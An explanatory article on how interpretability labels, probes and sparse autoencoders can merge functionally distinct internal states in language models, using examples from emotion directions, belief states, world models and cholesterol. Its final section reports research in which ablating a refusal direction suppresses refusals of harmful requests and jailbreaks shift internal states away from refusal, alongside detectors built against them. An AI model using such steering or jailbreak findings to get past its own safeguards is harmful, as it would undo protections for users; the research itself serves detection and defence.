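# Interpretability labels that merge functionally distinct internal states in neural networks

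## Internal states, probes, features and labels

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network by studying the numbers it computes between input and output. They label patterns in these numbers with words such as "deception", "refusal" or "Paris", because people cannot reason directly with several thousand decimals. But one label can cover patterns that the network uses in different ways, and predictions based on that label can then fail.

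Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, found two patterns for "afraid" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They identified the patterns using model-written dialogues in which each speaker felt some emotion. One pattern corresponds to fear in whoever is speaking, and the other to fear in the other party. They then artificially strengthened one pattern at a time while Claude replied to the greeting "Hi, Claude." Strengthening the pattern for the speaker's own fear produced a plea for help ("I don't know who to tell"), while strengthening the one for the other party's fear produced comfort ("You're safe"). Someone who knew only that an "afraid" pattern was active could not have predicted which reply Claude would give. The published replies are single samples, and those for a few other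 emotions, such as "calm", are muddled, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains this design by following a single token (a word or piece of a word) through the network. The network first turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes the information at that one position. Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last block, the network converts the vector into a score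 for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

An internal state is the vector of activations at a given layer and token position while a network processes an input. For example, the residual stream vector after the twentieth block at the word "bank" is one internal state. The same word in another sentence produces a different state, because the attention layers up to that point have added information from the surrounding words, such as "mud" and "fish" in one sentence or "loan" in another.

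An internal state is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in its vector. A direction is a vector in that space along which researchers read or change a property. Much of the field works on the hypothesis that networks encode properties as directions, so that the further a state lies along the "furry" direction, the more strongly the network represents furriness. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, finds good support for the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, but the strong form, that all concepts do, is false for some models. The two "afraid" patterns in Claude are also directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

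### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a labelled property from internal states. Suppose the property is whether a statement is true. The researcher collects some thousands of statements and marks each one true or false. She runs them through the network and records the internal state h at a chosen layer, say at the last token of each statement. Then she fits a vector of weights w and a single number b, so that the score

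w·h + b

comes out above zero for the true statements and below zero for the false ones. The product w·h multiplies each number in the state by its weight and adds up the results. Finally she checks the probe on statements that played no part in the fitting. If it does well, w is a direction for truth, or at least for whatever separated her two piles.

The researcher, not the network, supplies the labels. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe can therefore find only concepts that somebody has already thought of and defined well enough to build a data set. Simpler ways of getting a direction have the same limit. Sofroniew and colleagues got their first set of emotion directions without training a classifier, but they still started from a list of 171 emotion words. They had Claude write stories for each word, averaged the internal states over that word's stories, and subtracted the average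 over all the words.

High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can pick out the property from the state, provided the probe hasn't simply memorised which words go with which label. As a standard correction for memorising, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, train a second probe on the same inputs after giving each word type a random label, then subtract its score from that of the real probe. The difference, which they call selectivity, discounts what memorising alone could achieve.

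A probe's accuracy, corrected or not, does not show that the network uses the property, because a probe can detect information in an internal state that no later layer uses. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probing only to suggest hypotheses, then confirm them by other means, especially by changing the state and observing the effect.

### Sparse autoencoders and automated descriptions

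A probe is trained to find a direction for a label chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions that researchers label afterwards. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons proved hard to label, since one neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions and using only a few at a time.

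An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite internal states as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set theirs up as follows. The encoder computes an activation for each entry i:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

This has the form of a probe's score, with negative values cut to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the state from the entries that are active:

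ĥ = a + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the vectors e and d and the offsets to jointly minimize two quantities: the squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ, and the sum of the activations, each weighted by the length of its vector dᵢ. The second quantity keeps most activations at zero. Training uses no labels. Each entry is a feature with a read side eᵢ, which determines what activates it, and a write side dᵢ, which it adds to the reconstruction. The two sides need not match in meaning.

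The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the internal states. The features do not capture the remaining variance, so their labels cannot describe it.

A new feature is identified only by a number. To describe it automatically, researchers run a large body of text through the network and the SAE, keep the passages in which the feature is most active, and show them to a language model with the activation marked at each token. The model writes a phrase describing what the passages have in common. A person or another model can then test the phrase by using it to predict how active the feature will be on new text. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such descriptions, lists one feature of the model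 Llama 3.1 8B as "references to the concept of deception or lies".

A label's wording depends on the model that writes it. For one feature of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia shows "instances of lying or falsehoods" from one describing model and "instances of the word 'lying' and related variations indicating deception" from a later one. These labels lead to different predictions about when the feature activates. A politician's false statement about a budget fits the first label, but it fits the second only if somebody calls it a lie. A newer method, Natural Language Autoencoders, describes internal states rather than dictionary features. Anthropic has used it to train Claude to turn internal states into readable text.

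### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to observe its effects. Ablation removes a feature or direction. To ablate a direction v of length one, the researcher replaces h by h − (h·v)v and checks whether the behaviour in question gets worse. Steering adds a direction, replacing h by h + αv, where α sets the strength. The experiment with "Hi, Claude." used steering.

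An interchange intervention replaces part of an internal state on one input with the corresponding part from another input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If a researcher moves part of the Italian state into the French run and the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that part carried information about the country. The swap gives no information about what the prompts share, such as that the answer is a city. Many papers, including *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), use the broader term activation patching for replacing an activation in one run with one from another.

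### A label as a many-to-one map

A label is a rule that maps internal states to words, whichever method produces it, and it maps many states to the same word. Merging means giving one label to internal states that differ in a way the label does not record.

Interpretability labels unavoidably merge some internal states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components, randomly initialized weights and ordinary training by gradient descent. Two prompts can still share a state if the model is deliberately constructed that way or if its numbers are rounded, but the paper reports no such case in billions of comparisons across six language models. A label that applies to more than one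 prompt therefore covers more than one state. If every difference between states required a new label, each prompt would need its own, and nothing learned on one prompt would carry over to the next.

A label is faulty when it hides a difference that matters to the question being asked, and the formal test for safe merging makes this precise. "Afraid" is a good label for finding dialogues in which fear plays a part, but a bad one for predicting what Claude will write next, because it leaves out whose fear it is. Requiring a label to separate only functionally distinct states is more promising than requiring it to separate all states that differ, but it is still too demanding. Two internal states are functionally distinct if, in at least one context, putting one rather than the other in the same place would change the network's later computation or output. Taken strictly, that includes a change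 in the sixth decimal of one probability.

Many researchers hope to find the network's own units, to carve it "at its joints", as Sharkey and colleagues put it. If such units exist, a label that covers two of them is wrong, whatever question a researcher is asking. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct division. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the real level, and on this view a division of a network is justified if it helps with prediction, explanation or control. Labels can be judged without settling the dispute, because any prediction is about something specific and a label can be tested against that.

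### Where merging enters

A researcher training a probe for "deception" may give examples of white lies, role-play and deliberate fraud the same label. Training then fits the probe only to separate these examples from honest ones, so the merging happens in the probe.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labelled examples, but it can merge distinct states in its dictionary before anyone labels the features. The dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and training penalises feature activity. One feature may end up responding to both white lies and fraud because a second feature would not improve reconstruction enough to justify another entry.

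Even when the dictionary keeps two features apart, their written descriptions can merge them. The describing model is given a few dozen passages for each feature and may write "references to deception" both times. People also merge features by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, call their feature labels "very rough interpretations" and group related features under a common name to keep their diagrams readable. Merging may hide important differences. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a feature that activates on stories about liars could reflect any of them.

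The behavioural category comes before all of these. Someone decides that certain outputs count as deception, and researchers then look for a single internal state behind them. Williams and colleagues note that the field commonly starts from the premise that many different algorithms can perform the same task. Two replies may therefore mislead a user equally well but have quite different causes inside the network.

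The remedy depends on which of the four is at fault. Rewording a description does not split a feature in which the dictionary has merged distinct states, and training a larger dictionary does not fix a category that is too broad. Faults also combine, so a probe for a poorly defined category has the defects of both the probe and the category.

Networks also merge distinctions themselves, apart from any merging by labels. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in photographs. Beckmann and Queloz explain such features by the training objective. Treating all these inputs alike helps the network predict the next token, and the network doesn't learn distinctions that never help prediction. This is consistent with the theorem about prompts, because the states still differ in their exact numbers even though later layers respond to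 them in much the same way. Using one label for all of them therefore loses little information. An interchange intervention, in which a researcher swaps one state for another, can help show whether the network merges them or only the label does. If the output stays the same in every context that matters, the network treats the states as equivalent, and if it changes, only the label merges them.

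## When two internal states can safely share a label

Two internal states can safely share a label if knowing which one the network is in would not improve any prediction that someone wants to make. Researchers can check this by comparing what follows each state when they don't intervene, or by swapping one state for the other and comparing what follows. The two methods can give different answers, which matters to anyone who wants to change a network's behaviour as well as predict it.

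### The predictive test

Suppose a network has read one of two texts, x or y. For the purpose of prediction, the states it has reached may share a label if every possible continuation has the same probability after both texts:

P(w | x) = P(w | y) for every continuation w

A continuation is a string of tokens of any length, so two texts can match on the next token and still fail the test because they differ on a later one.

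The test comes from computational mechanics, a branch of statistical physics that studies how much of a system's past is needed to predict its future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, consider a process that produces an endless string of symbols. They group two pasts together if both give the same probabilities for every future, and they call each group a causal state. Assuming that the statistics of the process don't change over time, they prove that no other grouping of pasts predicts better, and that any other grouping that predicts equally well needs more memory. A label that covers parts of two causal states therefore loses information about the future. Dividing one causal state among several labels adds detail that doesn't improve prediction. This gives a precise criterion for where to divide a system's states, at least when the purpose is prediction.

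One can also construct causal states step by step. The first step groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The second step splits these groups wherever the probabilities for the next two symbols differ, the third does the same for the next three, and so on until nothing more splits. A label based on the next token distinguishes only the groups from the first step.

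An older version of the same idea, from computer science, treats each continuation as either allowed or forbidden. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moves to a new state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. Two strings are equivalent if no continuation, added to both, makes one acceptable and the other not. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that the smallest machine for a task has exactly one state for each group of equivalent strings, and that no finite machine can do the task if there are infinitely many groups.

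A machine that reads binary numbers and accepts multiples of three needs three states, one for each remainder after division by three. It should reject both "1" (one) and "10" (two), but a single state labelled "not a multiple of three" can't represent both. Appending a 1 to each gives "11" (three), which the machine must accept, and "101" (five), which it must reject. Aguilar (2026) explains in *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* that causal states make explicit what computer scientists already mean by a state when they build such machines, namely the information one must retain to predict what the system will do.

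### The Zero-One-Random process

A simple process described in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a next-token label goes wrong. The process writes 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats, so its output might begin 011010011. It is always in one of three hidden states: S0 (about to write 0), S1 (about to write 1) or SR (about to write a random bit). A reader who joins partway through sees only the tokens and has to infer the hidden state. The reader's belief state is the probabilities of S0, S1 and SR given the tokens seen so far.

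Before the first token, each hidden state has probability 1/3. After each token, the reader updates the belief by multiplying each hidden state's probability by the chance that the state produces that token, and moving the result to the next hidden state. The reader then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reader sees "01". The 0 came either from S0, with weight 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, or from SR, with weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. S1 follows S0, and S0 follows SR, so dividing each weight by their sum gives a belief of 2/3 for S1 and 1/3 for S0. Only S1 could have emitted the 1, so the process must now be in SR. The next token is a random bit, and the token after that is always 0.

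Suppose the reader sees "10". The 1 came from S1, with weight 1/3, or from SR, with weight 1/6, so after the 1 the reader believes the process is in SR with probability 2/3 and in S0 with probability 1/3. The 0 then came from SR, with weight 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or from S0, with weight 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The process is therefore equally likely to be in S0 or S1. From S0 it writes 0 and then 1, while from S1 it writes 1 and then a random bit. The next token is again 0 or 1 with equal probability. But the token after that is 0 only if the process is in S1 and the random bit is 0, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

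The same calculation for every short history gives seven belief states:

| Tokens seen | Probability of S0, S1, SR | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The seven belief states give only five different predictions for the next token, because the histories "none", "10" and "01" all give 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2. A label such as "equal chance of 0 and 1" merges these three states. Someone who had only that label could predict the next token as well as anyone, but would not know whether the token after it was certain to be 0 or probably 1. Predictions for the next two tokens distinguish all seven states, so looking further ahead in this process separates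 no more of them.

The reader knows the hidden state for certain after three tokens at most, and from then on only the states in the last three rows of the table recur. Shalizi and Crutchfield call states like the one after "10" transient, because they arise only while an observer is still working out which hidden state the process is in. Transient states are easy to overlook in a long string, but a language model that has just begun to read a prompt is in a similar position to that observer.

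### Do transformers keep such states apart?

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, but merging states that differ only in later predictions may still hurt their performance, because a network that has lost the difference by the time a token depends on it will predict that token badly. This argument is strict for a recurrent network, which carries a single state forward from token to token. It is weaker for a transformer, which can use earlier tokens to recompute the difference when needed.

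Shai and colleagues tested this in 2024 on small transformers they trained from scratch. They knew the process behind the training data, so they could calculate the correct belief state for every input. They then fitted a linear map from the network's internal states to the belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal, and a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced it. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map sent everything to the centre and the fractal disappeared, so the original result was not an artefact of fitting a map to so many dimensions.

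The experiment relevant to merging used the Random-Random-XOR process, which repeatedly writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The network distinguished between states that a next-token label would merge. The researchers measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of belief states. These distances closely followed the distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and followed the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

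However, this result appeared only when the researchers joined the residual streams of all layers into one long vector. The last layer, which only has to produce the next token, represented the belief states poorly. A probe or dictionary trained on one layer of this network could therefore merge states that the network as a whole distinguishes. The network also learned from a process with only a handful of hidden states and two tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test whether it uses the belief states to make its predictions. They also point to a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing belief states linearly, so failing to find belief states with a linear map does not prove that a network has merged any.

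For a model trained on ordinary text, nobody knows the correct belief states, so researchers have to look for their characteristic shape. Beliefs about three hidden states fill a triangle, with certainty at the corners and mixtures inside, and beliefs about more states fill the corresponding solid, called a simplex. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such shapes in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. He grouped the 16,384 features of an SAE by the directions they write in, and picked out 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a simplex. Unrelated features can produce this shape by accident, so he checked whether a position within the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

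One group of six features seems to track grammatical person (first, second or third). It passed the prediction test for samples near the corners and had the highest score, 0.419, when Levinson steered the model towards a chosen corner. But the random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358 on steering, which overlaps with the scores of most real groups. This group also failed the prediction test for samples inside the simplex, where mixed beliefs would lie. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. His test also concerns only the next token, so it cannot show whether Gemma keeps states like those after "01" and "10" separate.

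### When the network merges or splits states itself

Whether a network's distinctions match those in the world is a separate question. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using the Myhill–Nerode theorem. They first show that checking whether each next move is legal reveals little. In their simplified Connect-4, two players drop disks into seven columns until the whole board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet on a board with 1,000 rows it makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are seldom full. The program treats all boards alike, but this shows up only over a long continuation.

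They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. For the compression test, they choose pairs of texts that lead to the same true state and measure how often the model allows the same continuations after both. For the distinction test, they choose two texts that lead to different states and find the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above 0.01.

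The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. The researchers trained transformers on lists of turns such as "north, east", each beginning with the origin and destination. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed, and a third from random walks. The researchers then tested whether a linear probe could read the current intersection from the last layer. Finally, they forced detours by occasionally replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one.

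| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The model trained on random walks almost never confused two different states, and a probe could read the intersection 99 per cent of the time. Yet for half of the states, the model allowed different continuations after two routes that had led to the same intersection with the same destination. The label "at this intersection" is true after both routes and complete as a description of the streets, but it merges internal states from which the network behaves differently. The models trained on shortest routes more often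 allowed different continuations where they should have been the same, and they also missed most of the real differences between states. When detours at 10 per cent of turns took them off familiar paths, fewer than one in ten of their routes remained valid.

Language models of the time showed the same pattern on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the arrangement. But when Vafa and colleagues gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same additional clues for both only about a fifth of the time.

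A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), looks for a rule behind such merging. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict moves in the board game Othello. They then gave every arrangement of tiles on the board a random value of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 examples, and recorded the values it predicted for other arrangements. They repeated this with 100 different sets of examples. If the network distinguishes two arrangements, its predictions for them should differ in many of these runs, and if it groups them together, its predictions should usually agree.

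Different boards often permit the same next moves, and the networks tended to group such boards together. The transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). All five kinds of network showed this gap. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the whole board, the boards they drew often had wrong tiles but still permitted exactly the right next moves.

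This need not contradict the Random-Random-XOR result, in which a transformer kept apart states with the same next-token predictions, because the experiments measure different things. Shai and colleagues asked what a linear map could recover from all layers together, while Vafa and colleagues asked which boards a network treats alike when it learns something new from a few examples. A network might retain the full board across its layers and still generalise mainly from the legal moves. The Othello transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, although the Connect-4 example shows that a network may need little information about the board to achieve this. Its score of 0.458 is well above zero, so it tends to group boards with the same legal moves but does not merge them completely. The test positions all came from the first ten moves of the game, in openings arranged to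 end in the same board, so later positions remain untested.

Whichever explanation is right, a label has to match the system whose behaviour it is meant to predict. If a network really treats two boards alike, giving both the same label loses no information about the network, even though it leaves out a lot about the game.

### The interventional test

The predictive test compares whole texts, and each text brings its own surroundings. An internal state at one layer and position is only part of what the network has available, so a difference in what follows may come from somewhere else. To find out what the state itself contributes, a researcher has to put different states into the same surroundings. Two states s and s′ may share a label, for the purpose of intervention, if an outcome Y is equally likely with either one in place:

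P(Y | s placed in c) = P(Y | s′ placed in c) for every context c

A context is everything else in the run, including the other tokens and the internal states at other positions. The researcher checks the condition with an interchange intervention.

This is half of a broader condition called causal abstraction. Suppose a researcher claims that a network's reply depends on an internal state only through the label "French" or "English". Swapping one "French" state for another should then leave the language of the reply unchanged, and swapping a "French" state for an "English" one should change it. If all such swaps have these effects, the labels and the rule connecting them to the reply form a causal abstraction of the network. Algorithms can search for labels with this property, and more than one set of labels may have it.

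Hardly any two states would pass for every output and every context, so a researcher chooses an outcome, a range of contexts and a tolerance. Suppose three states lead to refusal with probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, and the tolerance is 0.05. The middle state may share a label with either of the others, but those two differ by 0.08 and may not share a label with each other. The researcher therefore has to compare every pair of states under a label, not just nearest neighbours, and each pair must fall within the tolerance.

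Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show what happens when a label fails the interventional test. In their hypothetical example, researchers find that total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that change it. But total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The probability of heart disease is as follows:

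| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

"Medium" cholesterol covers two conditions with very different risks. In the example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other. So 12 per cent of the population have medium cholesterol with a risk of 0.1, and 32 per cent have it with a risk of 0.8. The average risk among people with medium cholesterol is therefore about 0.61, although none of them has that risk. This average is correct as a prediction for a randomly chosen person with medium cholesterol, but it is useless for predicting what happens when a doctor brings someone's cholesterol to medium, because the resulting risk will be 0.1 or 0.8 depending on how the doctor does it.

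A randomised trial of one drug would not reveal the problem. It would measure that drug's effect, but would not show that another drug that brought total cholesterol to the same level could have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines conclude that someone who knows only the total should report the whole range of possible effects or answer "can't tell". Steering a network with a merged label carries the same risk. A researcher who had steered Claude with only one of its two "afraid" directions would have had no reason to expect the effect of the other.

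The same example shows that a label can be safe for one outcome and unsafe for another. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that both kinds of "medium" carry a heart disease risk of 0.3. Merging them is then harmless for predicting heart disease, no matter how the doctor brings total cholesterol to medium. But "medium" is still ambiguous for a second disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone and has a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low.

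### Where the two tests disagree

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) work out how grouping by prediction relates to grouping by effect. They start from computational mechanics but add interventions, because that theory's "causal" states are based only on what regularly follows what. They consider a system that sees an image I and then either shows a behaviour T or does not. Their observational grouping puts two images together if T is equally likely after the system happens to see either one. Their causal grouping puts them together if T is equally likely after an experimenter replaces the existing image with either one, leaving everything else unchanged.

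In their main example, a hidden switch puts a vertical bar in the image and separately makes the behaviour T more likely. A second hidden switch puts in a horizontal bar, which itself makes T more likely. Both bars predict T equally well. But painting a horizontal bar into an image changes T, while painting in a vertical bar doesn't, because the paint has no effect on the hidden switch. The observational grouping therefore has to distinguish images by both bars, while the causal grouping needs only the horizontal one. Similarly, a barometer's needle predicts the weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. The reading may still cause somebody to pack an umbrella, so whether it counts as a cause depends on the outcome.

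Chalupka and colleagues prove that among all systems with a given observational grouping, almost all have a causal grouping that joins some of the observational groups and splits none. A researcher can therefore first group states by what they predict, then carry out one intervention per group instead of one per state, and join the groups that have the same effect. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the theorem to groupings of effects as well as causes. This is relevant to behavioural categories such as "deceptive reply", which group many different outputs.

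The vertical bar has a counterpart in language models. Suppose an internal state at one token position records whether a text is in French or English, but later layers read the language from another position. The French and English states precede very different continuations, so they fail the predictive test and should have separate labels for anyone who wants to predict what the model will write. But swapping them wouldn't change what the model writes, so using the labels to steer the model at that position would have no effect.

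The opposite disagreement is more dangerous, because states that pass the predictive test may not be interchangeable. Suppose a network stores one bit at an early position and another at a later position, and its output depends only on whether the two bits differ. Both bits are 0 in one prompt and 1 in another. Each continuation has the same probability after either prompt, so the prompts pass the predictive test and their states at the early position could share a label. But if a researcher copies the early state from the second prompt into the first, the bits no longer match and the output changes.

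The theorem gives limited protection against such cases. "Almost all" means that exceptions would have probability zero if the system's probabilities were drawn at random, but training does not draw a network's weights at random. The theorem also covers only exact equality, while researchers work with tolerances, and effects nearly cancel much more often than they cancel exactly. Finally, the causal probabilities of Chalupka and colleagues are averages over the hidden background. In the example with two bits, if both prompts are equally common, placing either early state has the same average effect, and only a comparison within each context reveals the difference.

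A swap can also create a combination that no real text would produce, such as an early bit of 1 with a later bit of 0 in a network where the two have always matched. A difference that appears only in such combinations may not matter for predicting the network's behaviour on ordinary text, but it does matter for steering the network, because steering produces combinations of this kind.

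## How a probe comes to give one label to different states

Training a probe means finding a direction that separates two sets of examples. If the sets differ in two properties, the probe may detect either one or a mixture of both, and the researcher will usually name the direction after the property she had in mind. The other property can be trivial, such as the format of a task, or serious, such as an intention to deceive.

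### Two properties, two filled cells

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for harmful requests. She collects harmful requests, which the model refuses, and harmless ones, which it answers. Harmfulness and refusal can combine in four ways, but her data contain only two of them:

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | How to make a bomb | (no examples) |
| Harmless request | (no examples) | How to make a cake |

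Let m be the average internal state. Suppose that harmfulness shifts the state by a vector u and harmlessness by −u, while refusal shifts it by v and compliance by −v. The refused bomb request gives the state m + u + v, and the answered cake request gives m − u − v. The simplest probe uses the difference between the averages of the two groups, which points along u + v. More examples of the same two kinds would not separate u from v, because the two vectors always appear in them with the same sign.

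The trouble shows only in the empty cells. If the researcher measures scores from m, a harmful request that the model answers scores

(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

where |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. A harmless request that the model refuses has the opposite score. Suppose u and v are perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1. The filled cells score 5 and −5, the answered harmful request scores 3, and the probe works as intended. Now swap the lengths. The filled cells still score 5 and −5, but the answered harmful request scores −3, and the probe labels it "harmless". It also gives the label "harmful" to every innocent request that the model refuses by mistake. Testing the probe on new examples from the filled cells would not reveal which of the two cases the researcher has, because the scores there are identical.

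Other ways of fitting a probe choose different weights w, but the training examples still constrain only the sum w·u + w·v, not how much each property contributes to it.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Researchers long treated harmfulness and refusal as a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, traces the idea to work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024. They found that removing one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Other researchers then often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness, and used it to predict whether a request was harmful.

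Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected the two missing combinations, harmless requests that a model refused and harmful requests that it accepted. They then compared internal states at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a marker that closes the user's turn. Researchers had usually looked only at the end of the prompt.

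The researchers compared the model's internal states at the end of the instruction and at the end of the prompt. At each position, they located the clusters for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, then checked which cluster was closer to harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model accepted them. At the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model refused them. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction, by subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful state, and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1.

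Clusters alone don't show whether the states at the end of a prompt represent harmfulness or refusal. A model might refuse a harmless request because it has come to represent the request as harmful by that point. The states there would then still be grouped by harmfulness. Steering could rule this out, but only if the experiment measures something besides refusal, because adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests.

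Zhao and colleagues needed an outcome on which the two directions would have different effects, and designed what they call the reply inversion task. Instead of giving the model a request to carry out, they describe the request, ask whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for a word of agreement, and a harmless one for a word of refusal. The typical replies were as follows:

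| Request | Without steering | Steering on harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction can't be a refusal direction, because adding it here makes the model agree. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues interpret the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that steering left the model's judgement of harm intact. But the same steering turns "Certainly" into "No" for the bomb, so it may push the model towards words of refusal regardless of any judgement, which would also explain the "No" for the cake.

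Separating harmfulness from refusal helped detect harmful prompts. The researchers built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by which cluster the model's internal state falls in at the end of the instruction. For Qwen2, it correctly classified 75 per cent of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model's safeguards, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. Some such prompts, known as jailbreaks, moved the state away from the refusal cluster but left it near the harmful one. Training a model to accept harmful requests left its harmfulness clusters largely unchanged.

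*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the average harmful and harmless states lay about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction, which had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal direction. The paper compared what refusal depended on in four models. In OLMo, interventions showed that it depended on harmfulness, and correlations suggested the same for GPT-OSS. In a third model it depended on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. A "refusal" direction may therefore have different causes in different models.

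*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* finds three separable directions in GPT-OSS-120B: harmfulness, refusal, and whether the model's written reasoning fits the prompt. The refusal direction separated its classes best, but steering with it had brittle effects. *HARC* (2026) also finds harmfulness and refusal separable, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the model starts its reply. Zhao and colleagues claimed only that some jailbreaks leave harmfulness intact, so the two results conflict only if theirs is read as applying to jailbreaks in general. *HARC* also trains models so that the two directions move together, which would make a probe for one a better guide to the other but would remove some of the cases that can be used to tell them apart.

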